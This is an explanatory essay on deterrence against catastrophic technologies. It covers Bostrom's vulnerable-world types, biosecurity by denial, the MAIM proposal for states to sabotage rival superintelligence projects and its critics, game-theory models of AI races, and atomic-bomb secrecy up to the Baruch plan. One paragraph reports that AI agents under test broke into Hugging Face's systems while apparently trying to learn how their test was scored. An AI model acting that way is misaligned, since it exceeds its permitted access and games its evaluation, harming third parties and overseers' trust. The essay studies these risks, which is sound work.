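To illustrate the first type, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If one person in ten million wanted to kill as many people as possible, there would be 800 such people in the world, and a threat that deterred 99% of them would leave eight. Type 2a most resembles the nuclear standoff, and threats can work there if both sides have weapons that would survive an attack. For Type 2b, taxes and fines may work better than threats of war, but only if someone can impose them on nearly everyone. Threats are useless for Type 0. The Castle Bravo bomb was about two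 and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and no penalty could have made them avoid a mistake they didn't know they were making.

Bostrom concluded that a civilisation might survive a black ball only with far more effective policing, including surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. He acknowledged that a tyrant could also use these powers. By his own definition, a permanent tyranny might be an existential catastrophe, so these measures could lead to an outcome as bad as the one they were meant to prevent. Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, but his types are useful even if it doesn't, because they show that a threat can fail for different reasons.

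### Engineered pathogens

Threats have some power to deter governments from using biological weapons. Iraq had anthrax and botulinum toxin ready during the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them, and Iraqi officials later said they had feared nuclear retaliation. James Baker, then the American secretary of state, wrote afterwards that President Bush had already decided against nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack, so if the threat did deter Iraq, it was probably a bluff.

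An attacker nobody can identify is much harder to threaten. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man. In 2008 it named a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who had killed himself shortly before. The National Academies concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. A contagious germ would be harder to trace than a letter, because it might spread through several countries before anyone noticed.

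Accidents are harder to deter than deliberate attacks because nobody chooses to cause them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A threat of retaliation could have helped prevent the leak only by making the staff more careful, and it could also have given the government another reason to hide it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

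Some groups also want to kill on a huge scale and do not fear punishment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Two years earlier, the cult had sprayed anthrax over part of the city, but had used a harmless vaccine strain. The cult's incompetence, rather than fear of retaliation, prevented many more deaths.

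Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that AI could supply the missing competence by guiding people through the design, production and release of a pathogen. They report that some AI systems without safeguards already score above experts on virology tests. Good scores on written tests weaken the argument that such groups will always lack the knowledge, though they do not show that an amateur with an AI system could make a virus in a laboratory.

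Biosecurity specialists therefore tend to prefer deterrence by denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt recommends slowing the spread of dangerous knowledge, finding new pathogens early, and protecting people from infection. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse requests for the genes of known pathogens. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage samples and look for anything growing exponentially, even if nobody has seen it before.

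Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow fast. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, about 100,000 will be infected after 30 days and about 100 million after 60. Once an outbreak is detected, defences such as masks and cleaner air can shrink it. If each infected person would normally infect three others, these defences must prevent more than two-thirds of infections to do so.

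Denial does not require knowing who the attacker is or what they value, and it works equally well against terrorism, accidents and natural disease. It can also prevent harm from someone who attacks without calculating the odds, whom a threat of punishment would not deter.

Hendrycks and his colleagues doubt that defence can keep up, because developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a germ. Esvelt would instead rely on barriers that work without anyone having to identify the germ, such as good respirators and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air. These have to be in place before an attack, and enough essential workers have to use them to keep food, water and electricity flowing. Denial is still the better option, but only if governments pay for it in advance.

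### From the fear of dominance to sabotage

Advanced AI is a more promising case for threats because the leading projects belong to a few companies in powerful states, mostly the United States and China. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

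Their argument starts with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state with sole access to it might invent weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher or by shooting down every missile. The most likely route to superintelligence is what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of one AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast overall, a decade of development would take a year.

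If the leading state built a superintelligence, it could dominate its rivals, or it could lose control of the AI, which might then threaten everyone. Hendrycks and his colleagues therefore expect a rival to disable such a project before it is finished. The rival probably could, because the project would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect, and the companies running them have poor security. If every government understands this, the threat of sabotage should deter them all from trying to build a superintelligence.

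They set out a ladder of steps from spying to war.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and spying on their phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling its training, making its chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, or openly hacking data centres and power plants |
| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or the power plants that supply them |
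| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Most of these steps are deterrence by denial, because they make the project itself fail. Threats against unrelated targets are deterrence by punishment.

Several measures are meant to stop this standoff from turning into a war. States would explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They would develop better cyberweapons so that they did not need bombs, and build large data centres far from cities. They would agree not to bury or fortify these data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Inspections would help states distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. Controls would keep AI chips from terrorists and reckless governments, whom the threat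 of sabotage might not deter.

Hendrycks and his colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. It is meant to give states time to agree on better ways to check what the others are doing.

Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, and secure weapons give both sides time to wait, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to stop something that has not happened yet. MAIM also depends on keeping AI projects vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. They argue that critics should not judge MAIM by the conditions for nuclear retaliation. For example, sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who did it.

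### Would a state know when to strike?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments cannot see a rival's progress in AI well enough to deter it. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and leave no visible trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than American competitors. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, at many laboratories at once. Spying also creates tension, because the information a state needs to monitor a rival's project is useful for copying it.

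Arnold distinguishes two mistakes a state might make. It might attack a rival that is stockpiling chips only for an ordinary computing service, or it might miss a real breakthrough and find itself dominated. The first mistake is hard to avoid if few projects are real bids for dominance. Suppose one large AI project in a hundred is such a bid, and spies recognise 90% of the real bids but wrongly flag 5% of the harmless projects. Out of 10,000 projects, they would flag 90 real bids and 495 harmless projects, so about 85% of the alarms would be false.

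Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence even without MAIM, and that MAIM would improve visibility by encouraging inspections. They are right that the fear of being overtaken would exist anyway. But a government that has promised to attack on certain evidence is less free to wait for better evidence, so MAIM could make a false alarm more harmful unless the inspections come first.

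Even with perfect information, a state would not know which step should trigger sabotage. A nuclear explosion is a clear red line, but David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* that AI research has no such threshold. A company that builds a better programming assistant also improves its ability to automate AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after its main training. A state could therefore approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as "salami slicing".

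Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line: a large number of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. Abecassis fears that this process could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months to years. They add that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

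Ambiguity works in that example partly because everyone would recognise the collapse of a national power grid. Full automation of AI research is more likely to arrive gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. If AI does half of the research one year and nearly all of it two years later, rival governments could easily disagree about whether anyone has crossed the line. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. That would be easier to monitor, but it would mean giving up many of AI's benefits, which governments might consider too great a sacrifice.

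### Would sabotage stop the project?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis adds that developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore the last good version if someone corrupts the model. He cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China kept sabotaging each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

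The threat of delay alone may not deter a government from pursuing an AI project. Suppose the government values world dominance at 1,000 and the project costs 10. The project is worth trying if its chance of success is above 1%. Sabotage that defeats nine attempts in ten still leaves an expected gain of 90 (0.1 × 1,000 − 10). If each defeat also brings a penalty of 200, the expected result becomes a loss of 90 (90 − 0.9 × 200). MAIM might therefore work only with threats that go well beyond the AI project, which Abecassis regards as much more likely to lead to war.

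In a 2025 critique for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr found a related weakness. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so if sabotage is the only penalty, the state may have little to lose by trying.

Hendrycks and Khoja think this underestimates how fragile the industry is. The best AI chips come from a supply chain that powerful states could block for months or years. Protecting a project against every kind of attack would also take money and time away from research. And if a state fortified its data centres and refused all talks despite repeated sabotage, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions.

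Whether a delay is long enough depends on its purpose. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States. If sabotage delayed only the American project by six months, it would remove the American lead. The same delay would do little to stop both countries from building superintelligence a few months later, and it would not make either project safer if they were still racing. MAIM is therefore more plausible as a way to preserve a balance of power than as a way to prevent dangerous AI.

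### Would it start a war?

The RAND authors mainly fear escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each would also have to watch the other constantly for a danger that nobody can define, producing what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders believed that, they might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

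MAIM could also revive the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described. Arnold imagines each government expecting its rival to attack once the rival believes superintelligence is close, and concluding that it should strike first. Secure submarines reduce this fear between nuclear powers, but under MAIM, states would leave their data centres exposed, which makes the fear harder to remove.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja think that description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also think that without a recognised series of limited, escalating steps, a frightened government might go straight to war.

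Other writers agree that racing is dangerous in itself. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make nuclear relations less stable and leave less time for safety research. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence. Corin Katzke and Futerman used game theory and found that such a race would threaten international stability even more than the nuclear arms race did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*.

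Refusing to threaten sabotage therefore does not make a country safe, since it could still be in a race that ends in war, but MAIM is not necessarily the best alternative. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other's research, watch it closely, and make its own data centres and vital services harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

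These proposals conflict with MAIM, under which fortified data centres count as a provocation. Which approach is better depends largely on whether a lead in AI could bring sudden dominance. If it could, a fortified project would be frightening because nobody could stop it. If power is more likely to shift gradually, fortification makes a surprise attack less tempting and gives both sides time to respond.

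### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

One might expect governments to become more cautious as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this holds for nuclear weapons but not for AI. Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of the attack, *D* the harm from retaliation, and π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy completely. If it waits, nothing changes, which counts as zero. It breaks even when

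π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0.

Solving for *V* gives the smallest prize that would make the attack worthwhile:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth at least 122 (110/0.9). If the chance is 10%, the prize must be worth at least 9,100 (910/0.1). Secure weapons protect their owner by lowering π, which raises the required prize. A more destructive war also raises it.

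For AI, Tan uses π for the chance that the new system is safe and *D* for the harm to each country if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the country that deploys the system first gets π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. The country that waits gets −(1 − π)*D*, because a disaster caused by its rival harms it just as much. The expected harm from a disaster is the same for both, so going first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however large *D* is.

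| Chance of success or safety (π) | Smallest prize that justifies a nuclear first strike | Smallest prize that justifies deploying AI first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 122 | 11 |
| 10% | 9,100 | 100 |

Suppose the prize is worth 50 and π is 90%. The country that deploys the AI expects to lose 65 (45 − 100 − 10), while the one that waits expects to lose 100. Each would rather go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed it. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, the region runs from 11 to 122, and a worse disaster would widen it.

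A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry, and both countries can think this of themselves. If a country believes its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, going first appears to avoid an expected loss of 100 (0.1 × 1,000). It might then deploy a system with no economic value to prevent its rival from deploying a less safe one.

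The algebra is right, but the result depends on assuming that the rival will certainly deploy its system if you wait. If the chance is instead *q*, the expected loss from waiting is *q*(1 − π)*D*, and the size of the disaster no longer cancels out. In the example with a prize of 50, the expected loss is 65 from deploying and 100*q* from waiting, so a country should wait if it thinks its rival is less than 65% likely to deploy, and a worse disaster would make it more cautious.

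Tan responds to a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. He says their model describes a choice made before the race starts, while his describes a race already under way. That may be so, but governments can still try to change what they expect of each other during a race. An agreement with inspections would help by lowering *q*, and a credible threat of sabotage might too. Tan's result therefore counts less clearly against MAIM than his comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

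### Would the leader dominate?

Tan's result and MAIM both depend on the assumption that the leader gains nearly everything. Tan allows the follower a share *S* of the benefits but expects it to be close to zero. When π is 90%, the suicide region disappears once the follower can expect about 48% of the benefits. Tan therefore suggests agreements to share the gains, together with legal liability for unsafe deployment.

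There are good reasons to doubt total dominance even without such agreements. Wildeford and Delaney note that AI progress was fairly steady between 2022 and 2025, that a rival might steal the leading model, and that nuclear states could protect their weapons against AI-assisted attacks. Mazarr expects AI to make large gains in some fields and few in others, and thinks discoveries will often take years to become working weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent.

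Disarming a nuclear state requires near-perfect success, because a single surviving missile submarine could still destroy many cities. But a new sensor could reveal every submarine at once, and Hendrycks and his colleagues fear this kind of breakthrough.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the present gap between countries is weak evidence of how large the gap will be once AI research is automated. If the leader's research sped up tenfold, a lead of six months would amount to five years of progress at today's rate. That lead would bring military dominance only if the leader could also build, test and deploy new weapons before its rivals noticed. Total dominance is therefore possible but far from certain, which makes it a weak basis for a threat to attack. Governments may still act on the fear of it. Rendall and his colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states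 quick to attack in a crisis.

They doubt, though, that governments will go to war over AI soon. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear state attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, since the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 to keep missiles out of Cuba.

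Rendall and his colleagues describe American policy as closer to racing than to accepting mutual vulnerability. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI first, and in September 2026 President Trump was still insisting that the United States would stay ahead. Rendall and his colleagues do not think China is yet determined to reach superintelligence first, and Mazarr says Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. MAIM requires both governments to recognise a sudden danger that, on this evidence, neither seems to expect.

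### When national security makes everyone less safe

Hendrycks and his colleagues think governments should treat AI as a matter of national security. The political scientist Nathan Sears saw a danger in treating threats to humanity this way. In *Existential Security* (2020) and later work, he argued that governments usually protect themselves by becoming stronger than their rivals. This can make sense against another state, but when the danger is a technology that could destroy everyone, it leads to more of the technology, more secrecy and less willingness to cooperate.

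Sears studied why great powers so often fail to act together against dangers they admit threaten all of humanity. He found that rivalry tends to shift a government's aim from protecting humanity to protecting its own nation from enemies. A government with the second aim may build a dangerous weapon because its rival might build one first. Tan's model is a precise version of this problem, in which each country chooses what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

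The reply to Sears is that a national security approach gets results, because governments spend heavily on defence and their intelligence agencies can already watch rival AI projects. Hendrycks and his colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development as wishful thinking because armies want the abilities it would forbid. They also think a treaty would be ineffective without the threat of force. Sears's argument shows that a policy can succeed as national defence and still increase the danger to everyone, including the country that adopts it, but it does not show that governments can ignore their rivals.

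Rendall and his colleagues list three dangers in an AI race: being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI altogether. A threat may discourage a rival state from trying to get ahead, but it cannot prevent an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had not ordered the attack, so a threat against the American government could not have deterred it.

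Threats can still influence decisions that affect the risk of accidents, such as whether to start a dangerous project or how quickly to finish it. Sometimes they make those decisions worse. A company that expects sabotage may hurry to finish before it happens, and a government that expects a military response to a loss of control has a strong reason to conceal it, even though other countries would need to know at once.

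## Why did the early attempts to contain the atomic bomb fail?

Governments came to rely on nuclear deterrence only after other attempts to contain the atomic bomb had failed. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep the key discoveries from Germany. In 1945 some of the scientists who had built the bomb tried to influence how the United States used it, and in 1946 the United Nations debated putting the whole technology under international control. By 1951 the United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs and were working on hydrogen bombs.

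### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could break up an atom and release more than one new neutron, each of those could break up another atom, and the reaction would grow exponentially. Szilard saw that this might make a bomb possible. He did not yet know of any material that would sustain the reaction, but he applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British navy to keep it secret.

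In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom, and published the result almost immediately. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing anything that might help Germany build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia, disagreed. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Fermi called the possibility remote, by which he meant about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying, he would be alarmed.

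Szilard persuaded Fermi to hold back some results but could not persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later and then started a nuclear project. The table lists five of the discoveries he discusses.

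| Discovery | Secret or published? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of a chain reaction (1933) | Szilard kept it secret | Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it in early 1939 |
| The number of neutrons fission releases (1939) | Joliot-Curie published it | Germany started a nuclear project |
| Graphite works well in a reactor (1940) | Fermi withheld it | German physicists mismeasured graphite and rejected it |
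| How to make neptunium, which decays into plutonium (1940) | American physicists published it | Soviet scientists noticed the paper three years later |
| A reactor could make plutonium for a bomb (1940) | Louis Turner withheld it at Szilard's request | German physicists worked it out about two months later |

Graphite is the strongest example in favor of secrecy. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down. The Germans rejected graphite and depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks the Germans were probably forced to rely on heavy water because Fermi didn't publish his measurement of graphite. But Ord also notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. If Fermi had published, they might have missed his paper too.

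Katja Grace investigated whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology years ahead and reducing the risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced her study, she found that he had made several important predictions correctly, but that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His later campaign was more successful, because physicists withheld many sensitive results. It probably slowed the German project on average, but this may not have mattered much, since Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI adds that nobody had separately checked these conclusions.

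Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, objected to secrecy on principle because he thought world progress depended on open science. Secrecy was also difficult in practice, because one unwilling laboratory could defeat the whole campaign. If ten laboratories could each make a discovery, and each had a 90% chance of keeping quiet about it, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 35%.

### The race with Germany

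Other physicists thought the safest response to a possible German bomb was to build one first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. They told the British government that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon and that the most effective reply would be a threat to use a similar one.

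In the United States, Szilard and Albert Einstein had alerted President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt set up a committee, but Grace found no sign that it caused the later acceleration of the American programme. In 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew over to ask why the Americans had ignored its findings, and found that the committee's head had filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed the case in Washington. The full-scale effort, the Manhattan Project, spent over a hundred times as much in three years as the American programme had in the previous three.

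Germany never came close to building a bomb. In 1942 its physicists failed to make the case for a huge programme, and the work lost priority. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. Some people conclude that governments should be slow to assume they are in a race. Ord thinks the fear of a German bomb was reasonable in this case, because Germany had given its scientists official support early on and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

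The Allies did little to check Germany's progress, which is harder to defend. They put great effort into sabotaging the Norwegian plant, but Ord finds it puzzling that they hardly spied on the German project until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. With better intelligence a year or two earlier, the scientists could have tested the main reason for building the bomb while they still had time to reconsider.

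### When the German threat ended

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its effort to build one. Most accounts describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that many who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers.

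In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make it harder for other countries to trust a later American proposal for international control. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. A government panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered ways to do this but reluctantly concluded that none was likely to end the war. In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full surrender terms and had refused them, but the petition never reached him.

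Ord thinks excluding scientists from policy was a serious mistake. Roosevelt had reserved policy decisions for a small political committee, and the scientists' superiors told them not to discuss the subject. Listening to the scientists would have given politicians better arguments, but not a single answer, because the scientists disagreed. Edward Teller, for instance, suggested that using the bomb might make people understand how terrible it was and so help prevent a nuclear war. The Franck group was right to expect an arms race, but a demonstration might not have prevented one, since the Soviet bomb project was already under way.

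### How much time did secrecy buy?

Soviet spies had been reporting on the bomb since 1941, when John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the report that the American committee had ignored. In 1943 spies revealed that a reactor could run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, later supplied detailed designs. Historians often estimate that spying helped the Soviets build the bomb one or two years sooner.

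Even efforts to keep the bomb secret gave information away. Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of leading scientists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, released an official history, partly to mark the limit of what scientists could discuss. The first edition mentioned by mistake that a reactor could "poison" itself with its own waste products. Groves removed the sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the omission. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed a more important secret, that an atomic bomb would work.

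Ord infers that even a project as secretive as Los Alamos would keep its key ideas from rivals for only about two months to two years. He applies this to AI, where some people have proposed building more powerful systems first and working on safety just before those systems reach human-level general intelligence. If rivals are only a few months behind, there will be almost no time for the safety work. He accepts that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many communist sympathisers in Western universities, but suspects that spying will remain effective.

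The United States kept its lead in finished bombs longer than its lead in ideas. The Soviet Union knew about the plutonium route in 1943 but did not test a bomb until August 1949, four years after the United States. Roughly two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's costs went to constructing facilities, and only about 8% to research and the Los Alamos laboratory. Stolen documents helped Soviet scientists avoid mistakes, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build the plants. Ord's inference is therefore strongest for technologies that are cheap to build once someone knows how.

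### What secrecy did to decisions

Secrecy also kept Americans from learning what they needed to know. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how secrecy let Groves win arguments by telling opponents that they did not know the facts. From November 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Few people could check this estimate because it relied on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules prevented a proper debate. Carl Shulman has calculated that Soviet economic output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so the expense alone was no reason to expect a long delay.

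Military planners were just as badly informed. A plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Scientists who argued about policy also risked being treated as disloyal. According to Physics Today (1987), Groves wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, stopped him. Ord adds that nobody outside the project could review its calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

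Secrecy can sometimes help cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe mention that it let President Nixon explore an agreement with China that voters might have punished him for. But most of the damage they attribute to secrecy came from hiding basic facts from other American officials. The government could have told its own war planners how many bombs it had without revealing to the Soviet Union how to build them.

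### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In 1944, before anyone had used the bomb, Bohr urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell Stalin about the project and start negotiating international control. Ord thinks Bohr convinced Roosevelt but Churchill blocked the plan. He argues that, in hindsight, the United States had little to lose, because Soviet spies already had the secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that Roosevelt was convinced, since he was known for avoiding disagreement in person. They think his meeting with Bohr mainly left him wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

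After Hiroshima the idea quickly became official policy. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, then appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer drafted most of their report, which they finished in March 1946.

Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not think inspections would be enough. If countries could mine uranium and run any kind of reactor for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out whether each country was secretly preparing to make a bomb. Their report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Any such mine or plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever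 its purpose. Countries could still run ordinary power stations under licence.

The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have a decisive advantage. It would also do its own research on weapons, partly to keep ahead of anyone who tried to cheat.

The plan relied partly on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority was to supply to power stations. This fuel contained an added form of uranium or plutonium that was supposed to make it useless for bombs. The report conceded that a country with enough skill could remove the additive, and other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical. The report also left open whether the United Nations would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them.

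### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and made several changes before presenting it in June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a very different plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
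|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | The Authority runs only dangerous activities and leaves mining and refining to private firms | Countries keep them |
| Punishment for cheating | No fixed penalties | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violations under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
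| What happens first | Countries share information and transfer mines and plants in stages | A survey of uranium and other resources, including those of the Soviet Union | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |

The veto allowed any permanent member of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, to block the Council's decisions. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann thought the issue hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and the other countries could go to war without the Council's permission. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

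The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was a more serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only leverage in negotiations was that the Americans did not know how far its research had advanced or how much uranium it had. The plan would have required it to reveal both while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw.

Suppose Soviet leaders valued a completed agreement at 10 and expected to lose 30 if they revealed their plants and the Americans then walked away. Starting the process would make sense only if they thought it was at least 75% likely to be completed (0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30). Gromyko's plan created the same problem for the Americans, who would have had to destroy their bombs within months and trust other countries to punish their own citizens for building new ones.

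The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Talks continued for several more years without an agreement.

### Why the talks failed

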